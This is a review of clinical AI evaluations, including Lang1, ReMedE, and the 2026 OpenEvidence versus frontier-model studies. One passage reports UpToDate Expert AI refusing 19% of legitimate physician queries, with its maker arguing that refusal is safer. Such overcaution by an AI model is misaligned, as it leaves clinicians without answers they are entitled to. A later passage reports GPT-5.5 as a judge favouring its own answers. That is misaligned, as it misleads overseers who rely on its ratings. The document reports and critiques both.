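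The team collected 180 million notes on 11.7 million patients, written between 2003 and 2023. The notes came to about 80 billion tokens, and the team added 627 billion tokens of general text from web pages, books and computer code. They then trained models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights from scratch by next-word prediction, drawing equally on the notes and the general text. The 1-billion-weight model, Lang1-1B, trained on 314.5 billion tokens, enough to cover the notes about twice and about a quarter of the general text once. Training took about 30 days on 64 high-end graphics processors and would cost about $180,000 at cloud prices.

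The last step was fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. Software added a question to each note (will this patient be readmitted within 30 days?) and listed the options, A for no and B for yes. Training raised the probability of the correct letter. At test time, the software rescaled the model's probabilities for A and B to add up to 1 and used B's share as the patient's risk. The team cut every note to its first 512 tokens, a few hundred words, to match NYUTron's input limit.

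ReMedE is a benchmark built from 668,331 of the hospital group's notes. It has five tasks: readmission within 30 days, death during the stay, length of stay, refusal of the insurance claim, and the Charlson index, a score for chronic illness. Hospitals normally calculate the Charlson index from diagnosis codes, but here the model has to infer it from the admission note, so this task is not a forecast.

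### How to calculate an AUROC

Suppose five patients go home, two of them return within 30 days, and a model gives these risks:

| Patient | Returned? | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 0.70 |
| Ben | Yes | 0.30 |
| Carl | No | 0.40 |
| Dina | No | 0.20 |
| Eli | No | 0.10 |

The AUROC compares every patient who returned with every patient who did not. With $n_+$ patients who returned, $n_-$ who did not, and $s$ for the predicted risk,

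$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i\,\text{returned}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{did not}}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\right)$$

Each pair scores 1 if the returning patient has the higher predicted risk, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. Ana ranks above all three patients who did not return, and Ben ranks above Dina and Eli but below Carl. The six pairs therefore score 5 out of a possible 6, or 0.83.

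Suppose the same model outputs only "yes" for a risk above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. Ana still wins her three pairs, but Ben ties in all three of his, so the score falls to 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. The score drops by 0.08 only because the answers are coarser. This matters for one of the general models below.

AUROC depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients by risk, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged. A high AUROC therefore does not show that 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% return. Jiang and colleagues checked this separately and found that Lang1's probabilities were close to the true rates. For length of stay and the Charlson index, which have four and five possible answers, they calculated an AUROC for each answer against the others.

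### The headline scores

| Model | Weights | Training on the five tasks | Mean AUROC | Range over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | 1 billion | All weights | 0.852 | 0.767–0.959 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 70 billion | A small set of added weights | 0.805 | 0.704–0.915 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | None (zero-shot) | 0.725 | 0.604–0.942 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | All weights | 0.724 | 0.644–0.788 |
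| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | None (zero-shot) | 0.595 | 0.494–0.698 |

Lang1-1B beat every other model on all five tasks, but its lowest score, 0.767, means that it ranks nearly one pair in four in the wrong order. DeepSeek R1, the best of the 14 models tested zero-shot, scored 0.942 on predicting deaths but no higher than 0.711 on any other task. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this gap arises because published case reports describe the signs of approaching death but not the reasons why a New York insurer rejects a claim.

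The score for Llama 3.2 1B needs correcting, because it makes general pre-training look much worse than it is. The figure seems to belong to a single copy of Llama tuned on all five tasks at once, while Lang1's 0.852 is the average of five copies, each tuned on one task. The 2025 version of the Lang1 paper gives scores for both models after separate tuning:

| Task | Note used | Lang1-1B, no tuning | Lang1-1B, tuned | Llama 3.2 1B, tuned |
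|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | Discharge | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Death during the stay | Admission | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Length of stay | Admission | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Charlson index | Admission | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Insurance claim refused | Admission | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

On these figures Llama averages about 0.83, and the advantage of training on hospital notes shrinks from 0.13 to about 0.03. The larger gap matters to a hospital that wants one model for all five tasks, because tuning on all of them together lowered Lang1's average by only 0.004 but Llama's by 0.104. Some of Llama's drop may come from the training settings, since the team tested only five settings briefly before each full run.

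The 70-billion-weight model was too large for the team to retrain fully on their hardware, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. It scored 0.805, below the fully tuned 1-billion-weight Llama. The lighter tuning is the most likely reason, so this comparison is weak evidence that a small specialised model beats a large general one when both are tuned the same way.

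### What came from the notes and what from the labels

Lang1 had two advantages over an untuned general model. It had trained on millions of hospital notes and on labelled examples of each task, including 362,259 for readmission.

Most of Lang1's performance on the hospital tasks came from training on labelled examples. Jiang and colleagues saved copies of the model throughout pre-training and tested each one zero-shot. Its accuracy on PubMedQA and on school science questions rose as it trained on more text. On the five hospital tasks, it stayed near or below 0.5 throughout, even though half of the training text was hospital notes. Tuning a copy on general instructions first made no difference, so a failure to follow instructions does not explain the result. They conclude that predicting the next word does not teach a model to connect a note with what later happens to the patient.

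They also fine-tuned a model of the same design from random weights, with no pre-training. With all the readmission labels, it scored about 0.72, which was 0.047 below the pre-trained Lang1. (The 2025 version gives a gap of 0.070.) Training on labels alone therefore achieved roughly four fifths of the improvement over guessing that Lang1 reached with its score of 0.77. Llama 3.2 1B also scored about 0.72 on readmission after fine-tuning, so its pre-training on nine trillion tokens of general text seems to have helped very little on this task.

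Pre-training on notes helps much more when labelled examples are scarce. NYUTron needed about 10,000 labelled examples to reach an AUROC of 0.75 in predicting readmission, while the same model without pre-training needed about 100,000. This is an advantage for rare conditions, because no hospital has 100,000 cases of them.

Training on medical journal text worked less well than training on hospital records for predicting readmission. The Lang1 team tuned Bio-Medical-Llama-3.2-1B, a version of Llama with further training on published biomedical text, on between 100 and 362,259 readmission examples. Lang1 did better at every training-set size, by as much as 0.179 with 100 examples. This supports Wu and colleagues' suggestion that medical models do badly on clinical text because they were trained on the wrong kind of writing.

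The notes do not have to come from the same hospital if there are enough labelled examples. The NYUTron study included a model trained partly on notes from the University of Florida. With 1,000 labelled examples, it did worse than NYUTron at predicting readmissions in New York, but with the full set the two scored about the same (0.801 and 0.799). Models trained only on general and biomedical text scored 0.024 to 0.032 lower than NYUTron, a gap similar to the one between Lang1 and Llama.

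Lang1 with 7 billion weights was only marginally better than Lang1 with 1 billion. Lang1-1B has about nine times as many weights as NYUTron and was trained on far more clinical text, but its average score on the five tasks was only slightly higher. Its main advantage over NYUTron is that one copy of the model can do all five tasks.

### Is a zero-shot model a fair opponent?

With neither model tuned, the general model DeepSeek R1 scored far higher on average than the specialised Lang1 (0.725 against 0.51). These zero-shot scores are relevant to a hospital that can only rent a general model and has no staff to tune one, but they are misleading as evidence about specialised pre-training.

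The way the general models were scored may also have lowered their results. Jiang and colleagues had no access to GPT-4o's probabilities, so they asked it each question ten times and used the share of each answer as its probability. That allows only 11 different values and produces many ties. For the Charlson index they took a single answer and counted it as 0 or 1, the same loss of detail that lowered the score in the five-patient example. DeepSeek R1 reasons before it answers, but the scoring method appears to have taken the probabilities of the option letters directly, with no room for reasoning. Giving the zero-shot models the full notes, instead of cutting them to 512 tokens, made no significant difference. The strongest general models in the comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones could well do better.

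*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite on the Boston records. It compared general models, prompted to predict deaths and readmissions from discharge summaries, with fine-tuned clinical encoders. The team ran the prompts in April 2025 for a later version of the paper. The best encoder, GatorTron, which had trained on clinical notes, scored 0.915 for deaths and 0.760 for readmissions. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 0.975 and 0.876 with no tuning, and even Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights scored 0.966 and 0.852.

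This result is weaker than it looks. Hospitals write discharge summaries at the end of a stay, so the text may reveal whether the patient died. The sample answer in the study's prompt, for example, describes a patient leaving intensive care for a palliative ward. ReMedE avoids this problem by using admission notes to predict deaths. The general models also received up to 8,192 tokens of each summary, while the fine-tuned models received 512. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the general Qwen2.5-7B on the same 512 tokens, it scored 0.758 on readmissions, level with GatorTron. The extra text may therefore account for much of the general models' lead. The test set had only 200 patients, of whom 17 died. DeepSeek R1 scored highest on deaths, at 0.976, but got 0.582 on readmissions, so its score on deaths is little evidence that it predicts outcomes reliably.

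The same study also tested models on structured records, which are tables of measurements rather than notes. Which model did better again depended on the amount of labelled training data. AdaCare, a small network designed for structured records, scored 0.943 at predicting deaths when trained on 8,750 patients, but 0.800 when trained on only ten. The best zero-shot model, GPT-4o, scored 0.860. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also favoured models trained on local data.

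### New dates, returning patients and another hospital

A hospital would use such a model on future patients, so a fair test should use notes written after the training notes. NYUTron scored 0.841 at predicting readmissions when the test notes were a random sample from the training period, and 0.802 when they came from later months. Documentation habits and patients change over time, and a random split does not measure how those changes affect performance.

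Lang1's labelled training notes ran from 2013 to May 2021 for four of the tasks, and from May 2021 to February 2022 for insurance claims. The test notes came from 2024. The team needed notes this recent because Lang1's pre-training notes ran to the end of 2023 and covered the period of the team's older test sets. Outside developers could not have trained on these notes, because they never left the hospital group.

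Jiang and colleagues did not separate the sets by patient, so someone treated in 2019 could return in 2024 and appear in both, as would happen in real use. The model could then score well by recognising a frequent visitor, without properly using the new note. To check, they removed patients who had appeared in the earlier data and tested the same model again. The readmission score rose slightly, from 0.765 to 0.770, and the scores for deaths and length of stay also rose by less than 0.01, so recognising patients had not inflated the results. The returning patients were on average 13 to 16 years older than the others, which may make their outcomes harder to predict.

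The hardest test uses records from a different hospital. The team tested models tuned in New York on MIMIC-III, an older set of intensive-care records from Boston. For comparison, they also tuned both models on the Boston labels.

| Task in Boston | Lang1, New York labels | Lang1, Boston labels | Llama, New York labels | Llama, Boston labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.664 | 0.677 | 0.608 | 0.583 |
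| Death | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.831 | 0.773 |
| Length of stay | 0.652 | 0.648 | 0.616 | 0.552 |

Lang1 scored about 0.10 lower on Boston readmissions than on New York ones. Tuning it on Boston's labels hardly helped, so the Boston task is probably harder, or its notes less informative, and what Lang1 had learned in New York probably carried over well. Lang1 beat Llama in every column, though after New York tuning its lead on predicting deaths was only 0.006, well within the margin of error of about 0.03. Llama did better when tuned on New York's labels than on Boston's. For readmissions, this seems to be because New York had more labels, since the advantage disappeared when the team cut the New York set to the size of the Boston one.

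These results come from one hospital group that built both the model and the benchmark, and outsiders cannot get the notes they would need to repeat the work. The group plans to let trusted researchers submit models for testing without seeing the data.

### Extracting information from notes

Hospitals also need software that extracts facts from reports, such as the size of a tumour or whether a scan shows a lung nodule. The answer is already in the text, so the model does not have to forecast anything. Small encoders suit this work because they can label each word directly and run on a single graphics processor inside the hospital.

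The broadest comparison is *The DRAGON benchmark for clinical NLP* (Bosma, Dercksen and colleagues, 2025), which has 28 tasks built from 28,824 Dutch reports, mostly radiology and pathology, from five care centres. The researchers pre-trained each of five encoder designs in three ways: on general text, on four million clinical reports, and on general text followed by the reports. They then fine-tuned every model on each task. The pre-training reports came from a sixth centre, so no model had an advantage from knowing the test hospitals' style, and the test labels stayed hidden.

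The models trained only on clinical reports averaged 0.770, those with mixed training 0.756 and the general ones 0.734, where 1 is perfect agreement with the human annotators. Both groups with clinical training scored significantly higher than the general models but did not differ significantly from each other. The best single model scored 0.819 but still did poorly on some basic tasks. On the three that asked for the size of a lesion, it came within a millimetre of the figure in the report for only 7% to 18% of lesions.

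Some of the gain may have come from learning Dutch rather than medicine. Bosma and colleagues used whatever general models were available, of which one was Dutch, two were multilingual and two were English.

The advantage of medical models almost disappeared in a Japanese study with a better general baseline. In *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition*, Tsukiji, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to mark the phrases that matter for a diagnosis in about 20,000 abstracts of case reports. Some of these phrases are long. For example, the models have to mark the whole of a sentence giving the level of a diabetes antibody. The study scored the models by F1, calculated on characters.

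| Model | Type | Pre-training text | Case-report abstracts | External test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JMedDeBERTa(s) | Encoder | Medical, 0.56 GB | 0.758 | 0.788 |
| JMedDeBERTa(c) | Encoder | General, then medical | 0.757 | 0.788 |
| DeBERTaV2-base | Encoder | General and financial, 362 GB | 0.755 | 0.794 |

The external test was a public set of 100 case reports and radiology reports, in which the models had to find disease names. The general encoder scored slightly higher than JMedDeBERTa(s) on this set and slightly lower on the abstracts, but both gaps are too small to matter. JMedDeBERTa(s) matched the general encoder despite being trained from scratch on about 1/650 as much text, nearly all of it clinical documents such as discharge summaries. Medical pre-training greatly reduced the amount of text needed but did not raise the final score. The test documents may also have suited the general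 model, since published case reports are tidier than everyday hospital notes.

All five encoders in the study beat all the decoders, including Swallow-70B, which has more than 500 times as many weights. Swallow-70B scored 0.739 on the abstracts when it labelled the text directly and 0.713 when it copied out each sentence with markers around the phrases. The decoders were at a disadvantage because Tsukiji and colleagues tuned them with LoRA but tuned the encoders in full, and because a decoder labelling a word cannot use the words that come after it. Swallow-70B is also built on Llama 2, from 2023, so its result is weak evidence of how a current frontier model would do.

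## Clinical tools against frontier models

Most doctors who use AI choose between finished products, such as general chatbots and clinical tools. In June 2026, two teams of US academics each compared OpenEvidence, a widely used clinical tool, with frontier models. Physicians rated the frontier models higher in one study and OpenEvidence higher in the other.

Both studies compare whole products, so neither can show whether medical training improves a model. The companies behind the clinical tools also do not publish their base models or training methods, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

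### The NYU study: frontier models ahead

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues published *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. They compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and Wolters Kluwer's UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the team worked at NYU Langone Health, which built NYUTron and Lang1.

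Both clinical tools draw only on clinical sources, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 references in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as invented. They did not check whether the references supported the answers.

The NYU team used 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench tasks and 100 real queries that doctors had typed into the hospital group's internal version of GPT. A panel of three AI models assessed the benchmark answers, according to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. For the real queries, three of 12 physicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it. This part of the study also included Google's AI Overview, the AI answer that appears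 in ordinary search results. With six systems, that made 1,800 ratings. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, gives the scores:

| System | Type | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (0–100) | Real queries (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Frontier model | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Frontier model | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Frontier model | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical tool | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
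| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical tool | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | Search feature | – | – | 3.27 |

On MedQA, Claude led OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, so only Gemini and GPT-5.2 were clearly ahead. The gap on HealthBench was much wider, at 14 points or more. On the real queries, every system averaged above 3 out of 4, and the lowest-scoring frontier model led the better clinical tool by 0.28 points. TechTarget reports that the frontier models also did better on most individual queries, so this small lead was fairly consistent. The physicians' safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems, but their written comments often mentioned safety-relevant omissions by OpenEvidence and AI Overview.

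UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of the real queries, while the frontier models refused 1% to 3%. Its average score therefore depends heavily on how the raters marked refusals. If every refusal got 1 point, the answers it did give averaged about 3.7, above Gemini's score. If every refusal got 2 points, they averaged about 3.4, below all three frontier models. The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots* reports that Wolters Kluwer's chief medical officer argued that refusing a vague or risky question may be the safer response, and that the study had confused clinical quality with answers that sound complete.

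### The companies' objections

OpenEvidence wrote to the journal's editors to demand a retraction and a public apology. Its main technical objection was leakage: it said that frontier models had already seen the benchmark questions and their answers. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* also warns that familiarity with the questions could explain part of the frontier models' lead. (OpenEvidence has not given up on MedQA itself, and in September 2026 it announced a perfect score, as Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports.)

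Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, checked the public review record and found that the journal's peer reviewers had raised a related concern about how closely the benchmarks, their scoring and the models were connected. OpenAI, for example, made both HealthBench and GPT-5.2. The NYU team added the real queries in response. Adding stronger tests at reviewers' request is a normal result of peer review, although OpenEvidence presented the late addition as a weakness. The addition also makes the leakage objection less important, because those queries had never circulated as a public benchmark.

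OpenEvidence also argued that HealthBench rewards arbitrary choices of style. In its example, one of its answers scored 20% lower for lacking a particular email header. One example does not show how common such criteria are. Still, a tool designed to give doctors answers with references could easily lose points on a test that covers all kinds of health conversation.

Both companies criticised the real queries too. The NYU team published its marking scheme and some sample questions but not the full set, so nobody outside the team can repeat the test or check whether the selection was fair. UpToDate also complained that the sample was small and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers. These criticisms are reasonable, but two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, found the results on the real queries the most compelling part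 of the study. Ghassemi added that fluent, conversational answers may have given the frontier models an advantage with the raters.

OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company said that the authors had asked for access to its API, which lets other software send questions to OpenEvidence, to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the institution and journal required. He declined to comment further.

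Outsiders cannot check what the two sides said to each other in private. But NYU Langone builds its own clinical models, and the paper suggests that hospitals should develop such models and use them alongside general ones. NYU Langone's interest in these models is very unlikely to have affected the physicians' ratings, because they rated the answers blind, but it could have affected which queries the team selected.

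The lack of an API also meant the team had to enter every query by hand and collect every response, Oermann said in a news report reprinted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026).

### OpenEvidence ahead on its own users' questions

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used questions that US physicians had sent to OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026. They excluded follow-up questions, requests for paperwork and anything that might identify a patient. They then drew 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, half of them with details about a patient, and had Claude Opus 4.6 reword each one slightly. One question was what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass, and another was how soon after delivery to repeat a blood-sugar test in a patient with prediabetes.

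A group of 149 practising physicians compared answers to 620 of these questions, each within their own specialty. They saw two answers side by side, from two systems chosen at random from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, with the names hidden and the format identical. For each of five qualities, the physicians rated one answer much better or somewhat better, or the two about equal. About two thirds of the physicians saw only the text, and the rest also saw the citations. The main analysis used only the ratings made without citations, because citation style can reveal which system wrote an answer.

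The main measure is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system wins minus the percentage it loses. Suppose physicians compare a clinical tool with model M on ten questions. They prefer the tool five times, prefer M twice and call three ties. The tool's win difference against M is 50% − 20%, or 30 percentage points, and M's is −30. If the tool wins four, loses three and ties three against model N, its win difference against N is 10 points. The tool's overall win difference is the average of the two, 20 points.

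Feng and colleagues had four systems, so each one's overall figure is an average over three opponents:

$$\Delta_A=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{B\neq A}\Big[P(A\succ B)-P(B\succ A)\Big]$$

Here $P(A\succ B)$ is the share of comparisons in which physicians rated system $A$ above system $B$. The result can range from −100 to 100. Every win for one system is a loss for another, so the four figures add up to zero, and one weak system raises the figures of the others.

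| Win difference, in points | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | −19.4 | −13.7 | 3.5 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | −22.1 | −14.1 | −2.7 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | −30.2 | −3.8 | 3.1 |
| Ease of checking | 26.2 | −18.0 | −8.6 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy, citations shown | 35.7 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −9.3 |
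| Accuracy, HealthBench questions | 14.1 | −8.0 | −9.1 | −2.9 |

OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy is very unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 30.8 points). The lead is the difference between how often physicians judged its answers more accurate and how often they judged them less accurate, so it does not mean that its answers contained a quarter fewer errors. In direct comparisons with GPT-5.5, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 more accurate 14.7% of the time, and saw no difference in the remaining 40% or so. Many of the preferences were mild. When only "much better" counted as a win, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell to 9.6 points.

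GPT-5.5 did poorly partly because its answers were short. Its answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons, and in the few where it was longer, its win difference in accuracy was slightly positive. Length does not explain OpenEvidence's lead. When its answer was the shorter one, its win difference in accuracy was still +17.2 points, compared with −20.9 for Claude and −25.5 for Gemini when theirs were shorter.

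The five ratings are probably not independent. OpenEvidence had its largest lead in source quality, even though the physicians in the main analysis could not see the citations. They may have judged source quality by the guidelines and trials named in the answers, or a good general impression may have raised all five ratings. The median comparison took 127 seconds, long enough to read two answers but not to verify much, so the accuracy rating measures how accurate an answer seemed to a specialist reading quickly.

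### Who asked, who answered and who paid

Feng and colleagues do not work for OpenEvidence, but the company helped plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the physicians. Feng and colleagues planned the statistical analysis in advance, ran it without knowing which system was which, and published all the questions, answers and ratings. These precautions protect the analysis well, but they cannot correct for the choice of questions or for who agreed to take part.

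OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 214 responded and 149 (1.2% of those contacted) completed the evaluation. Physicians who answer an email from OpenEvidence may think better of it than most physicians do, and some may have guessed that its tool was in the test. About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts. The tool's win difference in accuracy was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 among the others. Familiarity with the tool therefore seems to have increased its lead, but was not the only cause.

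The questions are a bigger problem, because they are the kind that doctors already choose to send to OpenEvidence. The company can see what its users ask and tune the product accordingly. It had also received the original questions before the test. The tool had probably not learned these particular answers, because the interval was short and the questions had been reworded, but years of similar questions would still be an advantage. The 187 HealthBench questions are a useful check because they came from elsewhere, and on these OpenEvidence still led in accuracy, but by 14.1 points instead of 24.7.

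### MedGPT and the CSEDB benchmark

In China, a specialised model did better than general ones on a benchmark that the specialised model's developer helped to create. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark (CSEDB), which consists of 2,069 open-ended scenarios in Chinese from 26 hospital departments. Thirty-two specialist physicians revised the scenarios and supplied marking standards. Of the benchmark's 30 measures, 17 concern safety, such as whether the model overlooks an allergy or a lethal drug interaction. The other 13 concern effectiveness, such as whether it diagnoses common diseases correctly.

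For some scenarios, an answer simply passes or fails. For others, as in HealthBench, it earns a share of the available points. The total is a weighted average:

$$\text{Score}=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on scenario $i$, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is its weight, from 1 for minor matters to 5 for immediate threats to life. A mistake on a life-threatening scenario therefore lowers the overall score as much as five similar mistakes on minor ones.

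MedGPT, a medical model from the Beijing company Medlinker, scored 15.3% higher than the second-best model overall and 19.8% higher on safety. The other models tested were DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 scored about the same as MedGPT on many of the effectiveness measures, so most of its lead came from safety.

MedGPT was also the most consistent model. Wang and colleagues had each model answer 60 scenarios ten times and took its worst score for each scenario. By this measure, MedGPT's score fell by about a third, Gemini's and Qwen's fell by two thirds, and Claude's ended below 0.1.

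Medlinker is among the authors' employers, so the company had a part in both the benchmark and the winning model. DeepSeek-R1 graded all the answers, including its own. This probably did not help MedGPT, because any bias towards its own answers would have favoured DeepSeek-R1. The six models ranked in exactly the same order when GPT-4.1 or Kimi-K2 was the judge, and in almost the same order with GLM-4.6.

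The scores varied more between judges than the ranking did. Wang and colleagues describe the differences between judges as small, but these differences averaged about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team also compared the judge DeepSeek-R1 with physicians, though only on 411 oncology criteria, and found that it agreed with the physicians almost as well as the physicians agreed with one another.

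Language explains only part of the lead. MedGPT still scored about 10% higher than the other models on 210 of the questions after professional translators put them into English.

MedGPT's lead is much smaller on an outside benchmark, the consensus part of HealthBench, where it scored 0.902 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.893. Scores this high leave little room for a gap, and Wang and colleagues regard this part of HealthBench as a test of lower-risk situations. Even so, MedGPT has a large lead only on the benchmark that Medlinker helped to build.

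The methods section does not describe any step to keep the test items out of MedGPT's training. MedGPT's version label, MG-0623, suggests that Medlinker finished that version in late June 2025, near the end of the May–June testing period, when the benchmark already existed. Wang and colleagues did keep test cases separate in another experiment, on prompts for DeepSeek-R1. They refined the prompt on 120 cases, fixed its wording, and then tested it once on 60 sealed cases.

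There is no evidence that MedGPT trained on the test questions, but its developers could have trained it on the same safety rules that the benchmark rewards. The paper credits MedGPT's results to "risk-aware fine-tuning" and training material on safety. A hospital might want that training, but CSEDB cannot show how well it works on dangers that the benchmark's makers did not think of. The comparison also included only one medical model, so it cannot support the paper's broader claim that medical models have an advantage over general ones.

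### CLEVER: a vendor tests its own models

*Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, 2025) reports a test in which John Snow Labs, which sells medical language software, compared two of its own models with GPT-4o. To avoid leakage, physicians wrote 500 new cases, which covered questions about clinical notes, research articles and general medicine, as well as summaries. Physicians then compared the answers blind.

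Evaluators preferred the company's 8-billion-parameter model for the factual accuracy of its summaries in 47% of cases, and GPT-4o in 25%. On questions about notes, the figures were 35% and 24%. On general medical questions with no document to work from, the company's model led by five points in factual accuracy but did not beat GPT-4o in clinical relevance.

Dada and colleagues, by contrast, found that medical training often made models worse at working with clinical documents. John Snow Labs had fine-tuned its small model specifically for summaries and question answering, which could explain the better result. The company had also trained its models to be brief, and brevity was one of the three qualities the physicians judged.

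The study is weak evidence for several reasons. The paper describes the graders in one place as external hires with no previous exposure to the models and in another as employees of John Snow Labs, the company that made the winning models. The authors nevertheless declared no conflicts of interest. The graders agreed poorly on factual accuracy. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none, the figures for individual graders ranged from −0.10 to 0.14. GPT-4o is also much older than the frontier models in the two 2026 studies.

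### Why the rankings differ

| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues | CSEDB | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rated | Frontier models | OpenEvidence | MedGPT | John Snow Labs' small model |
| Questions | MedQA, HealthBench, queries to NYU's GPT | Queries to OpenEvidence, HealthBench | Scenarios written for the benchmark | Cases written for the study |
| Graders | Three AI models; 12 physicians | 149 physicians | DeepSeek-R1 | A few physicians |
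| Interested party | NYU Langone builds its own models | OpenEvidence collected the data and paid the graders | Medlinker employs some of the authors | John Snow Labs ran the study |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
| Web access | Clinical tools searched clinical sources; press accounts do not mention web search by the frontier models | Yes, for all frontier models | None | Not mentioned |

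In all four studies, the winners were connected to the source of the questions. Frontier models won on queries that doctors had sent to a version of GPT, and OpenEvidence won on queries from its own users. MedGPT and the John Snow Labs model won on cases their makers had helped create. Four studies are too few to prove that the source decides the result, but it plausibly might, because doctors send different questions to different products. Rodman told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. If many doctors do the same, each product may be better at the questions it usually gets, and both 2026 results could be right.

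The source of the questions cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the two 2026 studies also have conflicting results on HealthBench. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored at least 14 points below every frontier model on it. On HealthBench questions in Feng and colleagues' study, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers on all five qualities. The two teams used different samples of the benchmark and very different grading methods. The NYU panel of AI models scored answers against HealthBench's criteria, while Feng's physicians compared two answers directly, and a specialist can prefer an answer that misses many of the criteria.

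AI judges can change a ranking further by favouring their own answers. Feng and colleagues measured this by giving GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same pairs of answers that the physicians had seen, with the models' names hidden. GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, although the physicians had ranked it last.

The team compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Four systems make six pairs, so if two rankings agree on four pairs and disagree on two, tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Averaged over the five qualities, agreement with the physicians was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. The three judges' joint ranking also agreed poorly with the physicians, scoring −0.07.

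The same test suggests that self-preference alone does not explain OpenEvidence's low HealthBench score at NYU. Feng's AI judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was the best system, and differed from them mainly in how they ranked the other systems. The HealthBench criteria or differences in the answers are more likely reasons.

Human graders can also affect the result. The NYU physicians rated each answer separately and, as far as is known, were not matched to questions in their own specialty. Feng's physicians were specialists in the subject, so they were more likely to spot subtle errors, and they saw two answers together, which makes small differences easier to notice. Their agreement was still modest. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the qualities and was only 0.09 for ease of checking.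 Random disagreement like this usually makes differences between systems look smaller, so it is unlikely to have produced OpenEvidence's lead.

None of the grading methods in these studies measures whether patients would do better. Kucharski describes a study of an AI tool in Kenyan clinics in which clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for changing their documentation. When they did follow the tool's advice, they were more likely to adopt its harmful recommendations than its beneficial ones. A product that gives better answers might therefore not improve care.

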